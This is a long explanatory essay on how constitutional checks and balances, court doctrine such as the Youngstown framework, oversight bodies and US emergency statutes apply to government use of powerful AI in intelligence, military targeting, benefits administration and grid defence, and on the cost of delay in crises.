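# Checks and balances on government use of powerful AI, and the cost of delay in crises

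## What is being checked, and why does time matter?

A constitution creates checks and balances by dividing the power of the state among several bodies and giving each some means of restraining the others. A check is one body's power to approve, limit, inspect, stop or undo what another body does. For example, a judge can refuse a search warrant, and a parliament can refuse to fund a weapon. Most of these arrangements took shape before computers, when governments could act only through people and only as fast as people could work.

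Governments now also act through powerful AI systems, meaning general-purpose AI models, or agents built on them, that can do skilled analysis or take actions with little human help. An agent is software that carries a task through many steps without a person directing each one. These systems make some government work much faster, but the checks on that work still take time. In a crisis, people may die because of that delay, or because nobody stopped a mistaken or unlawful action.

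### What governments do with AI now

The CIA has used AI to produce an intelligence report without any human involvement, which Semafor described as a first in *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expected all its analytic platforms to include "AI co-workers" within two years. He also stressed that people would still make the important decisions, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. A wrong report does harm only if an official acts on it.

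Military targeting is closer to the harm. When the United States and Israel began their air campaign against Iran at the end of February 2026, US forces used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir command platform that draws on more than 150 data sources. People familiar with the operations told Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, that Maven also ran Claude, a language model from Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. After a month the total had reached 13,000, as O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. A military spokesman said the AI tools helped human experts, who could then concentrate on verification. A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams work in parallel, so they could spend longer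 than that on each target, but the pace limits how many targets a senior commander could have reviewed with care.

For cyber defence, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) scans the government's own code with Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Reuters' *US Cybersecurity Agency Uses Anthropic AI Model To Audit Government Software* (July 2026) attributes this to three unnamed people. Two of them said the audits had already exposed many vulnerabilities, but Reuters could not establish how serious these were. In criminal investigations, the FBI uses AI to rank incoming tips and has cut work from weeks to hours or minutes, according to CBS News' *FBI using AI to zero in on threats faster, deputy director says*.

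Figures for both speed and errors are available in benefits administration. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses a tool named Automated Decision Support to gather records and summarise medical evidence for disability claims. It does only this job, so it is not a powerful AI system in the sense above. FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026) reports that the tool helped cut the average time to process a claim from 141 days to 81. Over roughly the same period, the VA's errors in collecting evidence rose from about 66,000 in fiscal year 2021 to over 329,000 in fiscal year 2026, according to The Beam's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims*, an investigation by a newsroom at Arizona State University.

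The VA denies that the tool causes errors, and the two trends do not prove that it does. The error figures are raw counts, which would rise with the number of claims even if the staff and the software were no worse. More direct evidence comes from the VA's inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, who reported in April 2026 that 8,000 automated pension and fiduciary decisions or letters had left out findings in the claimant's favour and summarised the evidence incompletely. FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* covers a hearing where that report came up and a VA official insisted that a trained employee decides every disability claim.

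### How much of it there is

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and manage, publishes the official count of the US federal government's uses of AI. Its 2025 inventory, released on 14 April 2026, lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, of which 1,818 were deployed or in pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The agencies themselves class 445 of the uses as high-impact, a label for AI whose output can influence official decisions about people's legal rights or material interests. The VA reported 215 of those and the Justice Department 114, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*.

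The total's growth rate is harder to establish. Global Government Forum puts the rise at 105 per cent, from 1,757 uses in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* puts it at 69 per cent, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,100. Either way, part of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had begun to list research projects it had previously left out (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

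The inventory's gaps matter more here than its growth rate. It does not cover the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies, so neither the CIA's report nor the targeting in Iran would appear in it. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets agencies certify some commercial off-the-shelf products in bulk instead of listing each use. Agencies report on themselves, and the Small Business Administration's inspector general found a fraud-detection pilot, run with Palantir, that the agency had not listed, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*. Half of the 3,611 entries describe plans or retired projects. The count shows that AI has spread widely through civilian government, but it does not measure the uses with the most power over life and liberty.

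### Who checks, and at what moment

Where a constitution divides power, the legislature makes the laws, grants the money and questions officials about how they used both. The executive carries out the laws. In the United States, it consists of the president and subordinate agencies, and it also commands the armed forces. The courts decide what the law means in particular disputes and can order the executive to stop an action. Inspectors general provide another check from inside the agencies.

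The executive has always been able to act faster than the legislature or the courts because the person at its head can decide alone. A legislature has to assemble a majority, and a court has to wait until somebody brings a case. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) argue in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* that AI will by default widen this gap in the executive's favour.

A check can come before or after the government acts. Prior approval must come first. For example, police who need a warrant to search a house must wait for a judge, and they cannot search if the judge refuses. Review afterwards may end, undo or punish an action. It does not delay the action and can sometimes repair the damage, as when a court restores a benefit with back pay, but it cannot reverse a death from a missile strike.

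Authority given in advance is prior approval for a whole class of actions. A legislature or a senior official grants it before a crisis, so that someone lower down, or a machine, may act at once when certain conditions are met. The deliberation happens in quiet times, when it delays nothing urgent. But whoever writes the conditions has to foresee the situation, and a crisis may not fit them.

### Three levels of decision

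Government use of AI involves decisions of very different sizes, so whether a court or legislature should approve it is too vague a question to answer. A government first approves an AI system for a kind of work, then approves an operation that uses the system. Either the government or the system itself then approves a single action within that operation. Defending a power grid involves all three decisions.

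Suppose a government wants an AI system to protect the electricity supply from cyberattacks. The system would watch the networks that control the grid, detect an intrusion, and cut off a substation or reduce the load before the damage spreads.

The decision about the system comes first. Officials need months to test it, settle which switches it may operate, and name someone who answers for it. In April 2025, for example, OMB issued rules for high-impact AI in civilian agencies and gave them until April 2026 to adopt minimum safeguards, including a written assessment of each system's likely effects. Some agencies needed longer. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that the inspector general who audits the tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), examined five high-impact systems already in use and found no documented assessment for two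 of them. The IRS promised to finish the assessments by November 2026.

The next decision concerns an operation. Suppose an attack seems to be under way and the government wants grid operators across a region to let the AI system disconnect equipment by itself until the danger has passed. US law already has a procedure for grid emergencies in general. Under the Federal Power Act, as published on the government's govinfo site, the president gives the energy secretary a written directive, and the secretary may then issue emergency orders. The orders can bind any owner, user or operator of critical electric infrastructure, according to federal regulations in the eCFR. They lapse after at most 15 days unless the president authorises their renewal, according to Utility Dive, a trade publication. Such a decision takes hours or days and combines all three kinds of check, since Congress gave the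 authority in advance, the president must approve before the secretary acts, and the courts may review the orders later.

The last decision is the single action, such as opening one circuit breaker. The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal shows how quickly a grid can fail. It was caused by excess voltage, not an attack, but physics sets the pace of a grid collapse in either case. According to ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, 355 megawatts of generation near Granada disconnected at 12:32:57. Another 727 megawatts followed in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 more across five provinces one second later. By 12:33:23 the last lines to France had tripped and the system had collapsed, according to Enlit World, an energy news site. That was 26 seconds after the first of these losses and seven seconds after the second. More than 50 million people lost electricity,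 according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

No judge or minister can consider a decision in seven seconds, and an engineer at the control desk hardly can. Requiring human approval for each action at this level would in effect forbid the defence. The remaining option is to grant authority in advance, build limits into the system, and review its actions afterwards. But a fast action may also be wrong. The Iberian collapse happened through a series of disconnections, and an AI system that misread its sensors and disconnected a healthy power station would push a strained grid towards collapse too.

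The grid is an extreme case, and elsewhere the level being checked is less closely tied to the time available. A ruling on one veteran's claim is also a single action, but it comes after 81 days on average, so an extra hour of human attention would barely lengthen the wait. A missile strike falls somewhere in between, and the time available depends on the target, since a mobile launcher may be gone by tomorrow but a fixed building will usually still be there.

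### The two costs

The cost of delay is the harm that occurs because a justified action starts later than it could have. The cost of error is the harm done by an action the government should not have taken, whether that action was a mistake or an abuse. Veterans bear both when they wait months for money they are legally owed and are then wrongly refused it.

The word "justified" is important in the first definition because speed saves something only if the action was worth taking. The number of targets hit in Iran does not show whether the strikes were worth carrying out. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Experience so far also does not support the hope that AI makes force more careful as well as faster. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation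 for the monitoring group Airwars, looked at early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm.

A required step may also cause no delay, if the agency goes ahead without completing it. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the FBI disclosed nine high-impact AI uses already in operation and had completed none of the risk-management steps that OMB required for them. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, then missed the April deadline. Those steps should not be counted as having slowed the FBI.

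So the central question is at which level a check would cause a delay that matters, and what would be lost without the check. A month of testing may delay nothing that anyone needs if it happens before an attack, but could leave a region without its defence if it begins when the attack does. O'Keefe and colleagues list a version of this question among their field's open problems, asking when congressional oversight most reduces the executive's capacity and when the trade-off is milder than it first appears.

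## Who can authorise the state to use AI, and who can forbid it?

The US government's power to use AI in policing or war comes from the same sources as its power to use wiretaps or tanks. Congress can grant that power by statute, or the president can claim it directly from the Constitution. Disputes begin when the two disagree, or when Congress has passed no law on the point. American lawyers usually analyse these disputes using Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer, the 1952 Supreme Court case about President Truman's seizure of steel mills.

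### The steel seizure

Late in 1951, during the Korean War, the American steel companies and their workers' union failed to agree on a new contract, and the union called a national strike for 9 April 1952. A few hours before it was to begin, President Harry Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to seize most of the country's mills and keep them running, because nearly every weapon contained steel. He reported this to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later. Congress did nothing, but the companies sued. On 2 June, eight weeks after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

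Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority in 1952 that the power to give such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Congress had rejected an amendment in 1947 that would have let the government seize plants in labour emergencies. Two other statutes did allow seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. Its lawyers called one of the procedures "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. This argument about delay did not persuade the majority.

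Justice Robert Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, agreed with the result but thought that a president's powers grow and shrink with the position Congress has taken. His separate opinion has become the standard framework. It sorts presidential acts into three categories, which he admitted were somewhat oversimplified:

1. The president acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress. Presidential power is then at its maximum, because it combines the president's own powers with everything Congress can delegate. Anyone who challenges the act carries a heavy burden.
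2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. The president must rely on independent powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". Inaction by Congress may in practice invite the president to act, and Jackson expected events to decide such cases more than legal theory would.
3. The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. Power is then at its "lowest ebb", because the president has only his own constitutional powers minus whatever powers Congress has over the matter. A court can uphold the act only by finding that Congress had no power to prevent it.

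Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category, although no statute expressly barred a president from seizing a steel mill. Congress had created three other procedures for getting supplies or settling strikes, and Truman had used none of them. An AI programme could also fall into the third category if it bypassed a procedure that Congress wrote for older tools.

### What Congress can use

In Jackson's third category, the president keeps only his own constitutional powers minus those of Congress, so the result depends on which powers Congress holds. Congress alone raises and appropriates revenue, and Jackson wrote that it may decide how the armed forces spend money on procurement. A powerful AI system needs computing capacity, licences and contracts. Congress can refuse to pay for these, or can pay on condition that the system passes tests, keeps records or leaves certain decisions to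 people. O'Keefe and colleagues list the outer limits of such conditions as an unanswered question. In practice, this power is weakest when an agency can pay for a model from a general budget, because Congress has to know about the use before it can attach a condition to it.

Congress can also declare war, raise and support armies, and make rules for the "Government and Regulation" of the forces. Jackson thought these rules could affect even how the forces are commanded, though only "to some unknown extent".

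Congress can also make it an offence for an official to order a certain use of AI, or for an operator to carry it out. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 already makes it a crime to use the army to enforce ordinary law without authority from the Constitution or Congress. But the president directs federal prosecutors and can pardon offenders. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court also held that former presidents are immune from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptively immune for other official acts. A criminal statute therefore mainly deters subordinates and contractors, whom the next administration might prosecute.

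Most of these tools require a new law. The president can veto it, and Congress needs two-thirds of each house to override. Refusing money is easier, because an appropriation lapses unless both houses pass a new one. Congress therefore has more control over a programme that needs fresh funds next year than over one that already has them.

### What the president can claim

Truman's lawyers relied on three clauses of the Constitution. The first vests "the executive Power" in the president, and they read it as a grant of every executive power a government could have. Jackson asked why, if so, the framers had bothered to list particular powers, some of them trifling.

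The second clause makes the president commander in chief of the armed forces, but Jackson denied that it also gives the president command of "the country, its industries and its inhabitants". He would have allowed a president the widest latitude in using military force against the outside world, but saw no reason for such latitude when the president turned it inward over a lawful labour dispute. The distinction matters for AI because a government can use the same model to propose targets abroad and to rank suspects at home.

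The third clause requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that AI could change what this means. Congress wrote many harsh laws on the assumption that officials could enforce only some of them. If software can detect every visa overstay or tax error, a president might say that the clause permits full enforcement, or even requires it. Jackson's reading offers one answer, because he set the clause beside the Fifth Amendment, under which the government may not take life, liberty or property without due process of law. On that reading, a duty to enforce the tax code does not by itself authorise every method of catching people who break it.

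Congress has no authority over a few presidential powers. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) lists pardoning offenders, vetoing bills and recognising foreign governments, and adds the power to dismiss subordinates. It is unsettled how much of military command, if any, belongs on that list.

The case for the president starts from the need for a single commander. Alexander Hamilton, whom the Court quotes in *Slaughter*, thought that dividing the executive reduced its "activity, secrecy, and dispatch", and these qualities matter most in war. In *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), Chief Justice Salmon Chase, writing separately for four justices, accepted that Congress may legislate broadly for war but said it may not interfere with the command of the forces or the conduct of campaigns.

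The case for Congress starts from the military powers the Constitution gives it, which would mean little if a president could ignore the laws made under them. The Supreme Court has also enforced such laws in wartime or close to it. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), it held a navy captain liable for seizing a ship on presidential instructions that went beyond the statute. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), it stopped military trials that departed from rules Congress had set.

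Few people doubt that Congress can refuse to buy a weapon, and few think it can order an attack on a particular hill. Of the three levels of decision, Congress has the strongest claim over the government's approval of an AI system and the weakest over a commander's approval of a single strike. No Supreme Court decision settles whether Congress can make a general rule about single actions, such as a statute requiring a person to approve every target that an AI system proposes. Supporters would compare such a statute to the rules on the treatment of prisoners. A president could call it interference with how to fight a battle, and would have a better argument if it led to deaths by slowing the defence against incoming missiles. Congress seems to have the power to make a rule that applies to every campaign and leaves the commander free to choose whom to fight and when, but the rule would be much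 more likely to survive a court challenge if it made an exception for defence that must happen too fast for human approval.

### One order in three legal settings

Suppose a president responds to a series of bombings by ordering federal investigators to use AI agents to produce a list of suspects. The agents would combine tax records, street camera footage, and location data bought from commercial brokers.

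If Congress had passed a law authorising exactly this, the order would fall into Jackson's first category. That would settle who may decide within the government, but it would not remove the limits that protect individuals. A challenger would have to show that the federal government as a whole lacks the power, most likely by relying on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. That argument has some support in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), where the Supreme Court required a warrant before investigators could obtain a week or more of a phone's location history from the phone company. Whether the government can avoid that rule by buying similar data is disputed.

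If Congress had said nothing, the order would fall in the second category. The president would rely on the duty to execute the criminal law, and could add that Congress had known for years that agencies bought such data and had not stopped them, though opponents would reply that silence is not consent. Jackson's remark about events applies here, because a judge ruling two days after a bombing may weigh the order differently from one ruling after a year of mistaken arrests.

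Federal law makes tax returns confidential and lets criminal investigators see them only by the routes it lists, which usually involve a court order. If the president's order bypassed those routes to get tax records, it would fall into the third category, like Truman's. The president would have to claim a power to investigate crime that Congress cannot limit. Such claims are strongest for battlefield powers, which are very different from domestic policing.

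A single order can therefore fall into different categories for different kinds of data. The law treats the sources separately, but the purpose of the order is to merge them. Once the agents have merged them, investigators may be unable to tell whether a name on the list came from the purchased data or from the tax file. Even if a judge excluded the tax records from later use, the police could still have the leads. The Privacy Act of 1974 regulates how federal agencies handle and share records about people, but Bloch-Wehba (2026) argues in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3* that it now needs wider coverage and independent oversight.

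### Why a court may never decide

The first barrier to a lawsuit is that a person whom an AI system has picked out of millions of records may never find out, whereas the steel companies knew that the government had taken their mills. To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a foreign surveillance law. The Supreme Court ruled that they lacked standing because they could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or certainly would. O'Keefe and colleagues add that an AI agent acting online may leave no sign that it works for a government, so even a person who knows of the injury may not know whom to sue.

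A criminal defendant is better placed to challenge the government's use of AI, being plainly affected and able to ask the judge to exclude unlawful evidence. But investigators may use the AI system only for the first lead and then build the case from other evidence, so the defence may not learn that the system was used. People whom the system flagged and investigators then cleared are even less likely to find out.

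Secrecy can end a case even when the plaintiff has standing. Under the state secrets privilege, the government can withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, and a court may dismiss the case if it cannot proceed without that evidence. Court rulings can also stay secret. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews government surveillance in secret, and the law set a September 2026 deadline for declassifying one of its opinions. Almost two weeks after the deadline, the director of national intelligence still appeared to be withholding it, according to *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026).

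The political question doctrine is a further obstacle in military cases. Under it, courts decline to decide matters they think the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president. In 1998 US missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the US government had linked to chemical weapons. The owners sued, saying the strike was a mistake, and in 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed their claims without deciding whether it was. A family whose house an AI system had wrongly marked as a target would face the same obstacle.

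When courts do reach the merits, they tend to defer to the president on national security. Rozenshtein traces this from the Civil War through *Korematsu*, which upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from their homes in the Second World War, to *Trump v. Hawaii*, which upheld a ban on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries. He names as exceptions *Youngstown* and the rulings in favour of detainees after the attacks of September 2001, where the people suing could point to a visible injury, either a seized factory or imprisonment. *Korematsu* shows that such an injury does not guarantee success, but a case without one is unlikely to reach the merits. Analysing people's records without their knowledge seldom produces a visible injury.

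O'Keefe and colleagues warn that coordinated AI systems could finish an unlawful action before a judge can forbid it. Victims would then have to seek compensation, which is hard to obtain from the federal government.

### Who controls the overseers

If outsiders cannot see a programme, oversight depends largely on inspectors within the executive who have access to its secrets. They are less effective if the president can dismiss them for what they find. According to the unitary executive theory, the Constitution gives the president full control over everyone who exercises executive power, including the power to fire them.

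The Supreme Court adopted the core of this theory in *Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three. President Donald Trump had dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection and competition regulator. The law allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, none of which he alleged. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, who needs officials to help use it. Because those officials use the president's power, he concluded, the president must be able to remove them at will. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected the FTC and served as the model for dozens of other bodies.

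The best defence of the theory is electoral accountability. Roberts wrote that when officials use power badly, the people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". An independent commissioner does not answer to voters, and in the Court's view such officials often end up following Congress instead. The argument has some force for AI. If a police model wrongly flags thousands of people, a president who controls the agency cannot say that an independent board chose the model.

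But voters can punish only what they know about. The people who ordered the use of a classified targeting system will not tell voters about its mistakes, and a president in a second term cannot run again anyway. Overseers give voters this information, which is a reason to treat overseers differently from a regulator that writes rules and fines companies. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent attacked the ruling more broadly, arguing that no clause of the Constitution mentions removal and that the historical record is mixed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

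The majority did not say whether Congress can protect officials from dismissal if they have only investigative and informative powers. Roberts relied on the FTC's powers to make binding rules, decide cases and sue, and noted that earlier rulings had contrasted such powers with investigative and informative ones, which may merely assist Congress. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to keep an injunction that lets Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, stay in office while her lawsuit continues, as Ballotpedia reports. The Congressional Research Service reads that decision as upholding the protection of Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls it a narrow ruling that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. On either reading,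 the decision offers little to overseers of AI, who have no comparable history to cite.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which examines whether the intelligence agencies infringe Americans' liberties, may be the test. Trump fired its Democratic members in early 2025, and two of them sued. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them, writing that unlimited removal would leave the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. In July the federal appeals court in Washington suspended his order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). According to Bloomberg Law, it did so because only an explicit statutory limit can protect such officials, and the board's statute has none. In November 2026 the members' lawyer told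 the appeals judges that Congress had instead shown its intention to limit removal by moving the board out of the president's executive office, according to *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

The board kept working, and in April 2026 it published a staff report on Section 702, the law under which the government collects foreigners' communications without individual warrants. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) describes the report's findings, including a fall in FBI searches for information on Americans from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. The report was broadly favourable to the programme and came out just before Congress had to vote on renewing it. A favourable report is less reassuring from a board that has lost its opposition members than from a full one, though the figures may well be right.

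Inspectors general have weaker protection. The president may remove them but must give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen by email without doing either, including those at the Pentagon and the VA. Eight of them sued. Judge Ana Reyes found that he had almost certainly broken the law but refused to reinstate them, because he could give notice and dismiss them again a month later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. The case is still open, and the notice rule has not kept any of the eight in office. Even so, the VA inspector general's office published its criticism of automated decisions 15 months after the dismissals.

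Most officials who test or run AI systems rank below the heads of agencies. Some are what the law calls inferior officers, who have significant authority but work under a more senior official. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) reports that a district judge, in the first ruling on such officers after *Slaughter*, held that Congress may still protect them from dismissal. But civil servants usually have to appeal a dismissal first to the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose members the president can now fire at will. An engineer dismissed for refusing to deploy an unlawful system may therefore have legal rights but no impartial body to hear the case quickly.

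The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still respond by taking back powers it gave to agencies, or by requiring a quorum or a supermajority before an agency acts. It notes that such voting rules could slow or paralyse an agency. *Slaughter* also allows Congress to create independent agencies that assist Congress, as its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, already does. An AI inspectorate of this kind would be safer from dismissal by the president, but it would depend on the executive for access to classified systems.

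### Where the executive leads the legislature

In a parliamentary system the conflict in Jackson's third category seldom arises. A British prime minister normally leads the majority in the House of Commons, so if a court rules that ministers had no power to use an AI system, the government can usually ask Parliament for a statute that grants it. Parliament tends to refuse when some of the government's own members rebel, as they did in August 2013, when the Commons voted by 285 to 272 against a motion that would have opened the way to strikes on Syria. The prime minister, David Cameron, then gave up the plan.

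Jackson admired the British arrangement because Parliament can dismiss the ministers to whom it has lent extraordinary powers. He also saw that party loyalty lets an American president get things from Congress that he cannot command under the Constitution. When one party holds the presidency and both houses, the United States works more like a parliamentary system, but Congress still cannot remove the president by a simple majority vote.

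## What do emergency powers add?

A president who cannot get a new statute from Congress may already have authority to handle the crisis under an old one. An emergency power is legal authority that a government has only during a declared or recognised emergency. In the United States, nearly all such authority comes from Congress, because the Constitution has no general emergency clause. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, states in *The Constitution and Emergencies* (2023) that the Constitution's only grant of extraordinary power lets Congress suspend habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a judge examine the detention. Emergency statutes give the president authority in advance, so a president who stays within one acts in Jackson's first category, where presidential power is at its maximum.

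### Declaring an emergency and ending one

To declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president signs a declaration, sends it to Congress, publishes it in the Federal Register and names the statutes he intends to use. The act does not define an emergency, and nobody else has to agree that one exists. The declaration gives the president access to about 150 statutory powers, most of which need no further approval from Congress, according to WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*. The count comes from the Brennan Center, a progressive law and policy organisation.

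An emergency declaration adds only powers that Congress has already written into law. In 2025 Trump took control of Washington's police under a law that limits such control to 30 days, and said he would declare a national emergency to keep it. But as the Brennan Center's Elizabeth Goitein points out in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, none of the powers that a declaration makes available concerns the city's police.

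Each emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a renewal notice, and presidents routinely renew them. Jimmy Carter declared the oldest one still in force in November 1979, over the Iranian hostage crisis. The act also requires each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider ending an emergency. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* notes that earlier reports found no evidence of Congress doing this properly.

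As first written, the act let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in each house but not the president's signature. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) made that unconstitutional. In that case, the attorney general had let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country after his student visa ran out, and the House of Representatives, voting alone, had reversed the decision. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. In 1985 Congress therefore amended the act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. As a result, emergencies are "easy to declare and hard to stop", according to an expert quoted in Protect Democracy's *Presidential emergency powers, explained* (2024).

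Since the ruling, a president has needed the support of just over a third of one house to keep an emergency going, rather than half, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency at the southern border, but he vetoed the resolution and they could not override the veto, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, through a joint resolution that President Joe Biden had opposed but signed.

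The Preamble counts 48 emergencies in force, which fits the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a table that runs to June 2026. Any total is approximate, because presidents have neither formally renewed nor ended a few declarations, such as the one on swine flu in 2009, and Trump declared another emergency in August. The number has grown quickly. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported at least 30 in February 2019, and the Heritage Foundation counted 41 in June 2023.

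### New crises and old problems

Supporters of emergency powers point out that Congress cannot write a law for an event nobody has imagined, and cannot always pass one in time once it happens. The Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers* accepts this reason for delegating authority, although the organisation is a leading critic of how presidents use that authority. The Heritage Foundation also concedes that sometimes only the president can respond fast enough, and gives the attacks of September 2001 as an example. AI strengthens the argument because few legislators can predict what the next generation of models will be able to do. But Congress could not predict this when it wrote the existing emergency statutes either, so the limits in those statutes may fit AI as badly as the powers do.

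Critics on the left and the right complain that presidents declare emergencies over problems that are neither sudden nor new. When Trump declared one in 2019 to pay for a border wall, he said he "didn't need to do this" but wanted to build faster. The Heritage Foundation likens that case to Biden's attempt to cancel student debt, because each president had long known about the problem and turned to emergency powers after failing to persuade Congress. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, accuses presidents of trying to turn such powers into blank checks. Goitein counts nine new emergencies in the first eight months of Trump's second term, compared with 11 in Biden's four years.

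The count of 48 emergencies exaggerates the problem, because most are sanctions programmes against foreign governments and groups. Congress has largely accepted these as ordinary foreign policy, and renewing the emergency over Belarus barely affects liberty at home. Domestic use is better evidence for the critics. According to the legal publication Lawfare, Trump has used emergency powers outside the sanctions law to advance domestic policy more often, and on more subjects, than any other recent president.

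### Foreign threats and foreign property

The sanctions law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), applies only after the president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from outside the country. The president may then investigate, block, regulate or prohibit dealings in any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

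Presidents already use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) for AI. Biden declared an emergency in August 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, advanced chips and quantum computing, and Trump has since renewed it. In August 2026 Trump declared another emergency over foreign equipment in the electricity grid. According to Mondaq's *Trump Issues IEEPA Executive Order Addressing Risks Of Foreign-Produced Bulk-Power Equipment* (2026), the order also covers software, digital services and remote access. The energy secretary could use the order to stop a utility from letting a Chinese company's AI system control its substations.

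IEEPA gives the president no power over an American utility that uses an American system with no foreign interest in it. The phrase "any interest" is broad, though, and would probably let a president cut off an American developer's foreign customers. It would be much harder to use the act to change what the developer's model does for Americans. The president may confiscate property, rather than just freeze it, only from foreign enemies and only during armed hostilities or after an attack. Congress also exempted personal communications and "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied on those exemptions to block a ban on TikTok. An AI company could argue that published model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are informational materials too, but the courts have not settled that question.

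### The Defense Production Act

The president can use the main powers of the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law, without a declared emergency, simply by judging that an order promotes the national defence. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) describes how administrations of both parties have stretched the term "national defence" until the act became a general tool of economic intervention. In June 2026, for instance, Trump used its provision for voluntary agreements among companies to address munitions shortages, as CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports. That provision protects participants from competition law, so rival AI developers could use it to plan a joint defence against a cyberattack.

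In October 2023, Biden used a milder part of the act, Title VII, which lets the government gather information, including for studies of whether industry can support the national defence. His executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to report on their training, safety tests and protection of model weights. The government's best argument was that it could not judge the military importance of frontier models without facts that only the developers had. Opponents could reply that Title VII exists to measure industrial capacity, and that a continuing duty to report safety tests amounts to regulation that Congress never passed. The government's position was fairly strong, because the order demanded information and left companies free to train and sell what they liked. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on it.

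The threat against Anthropic went much further. The company's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance and for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026. Officials threatened to use the act if the company did not accept the government's terms by that Friday, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

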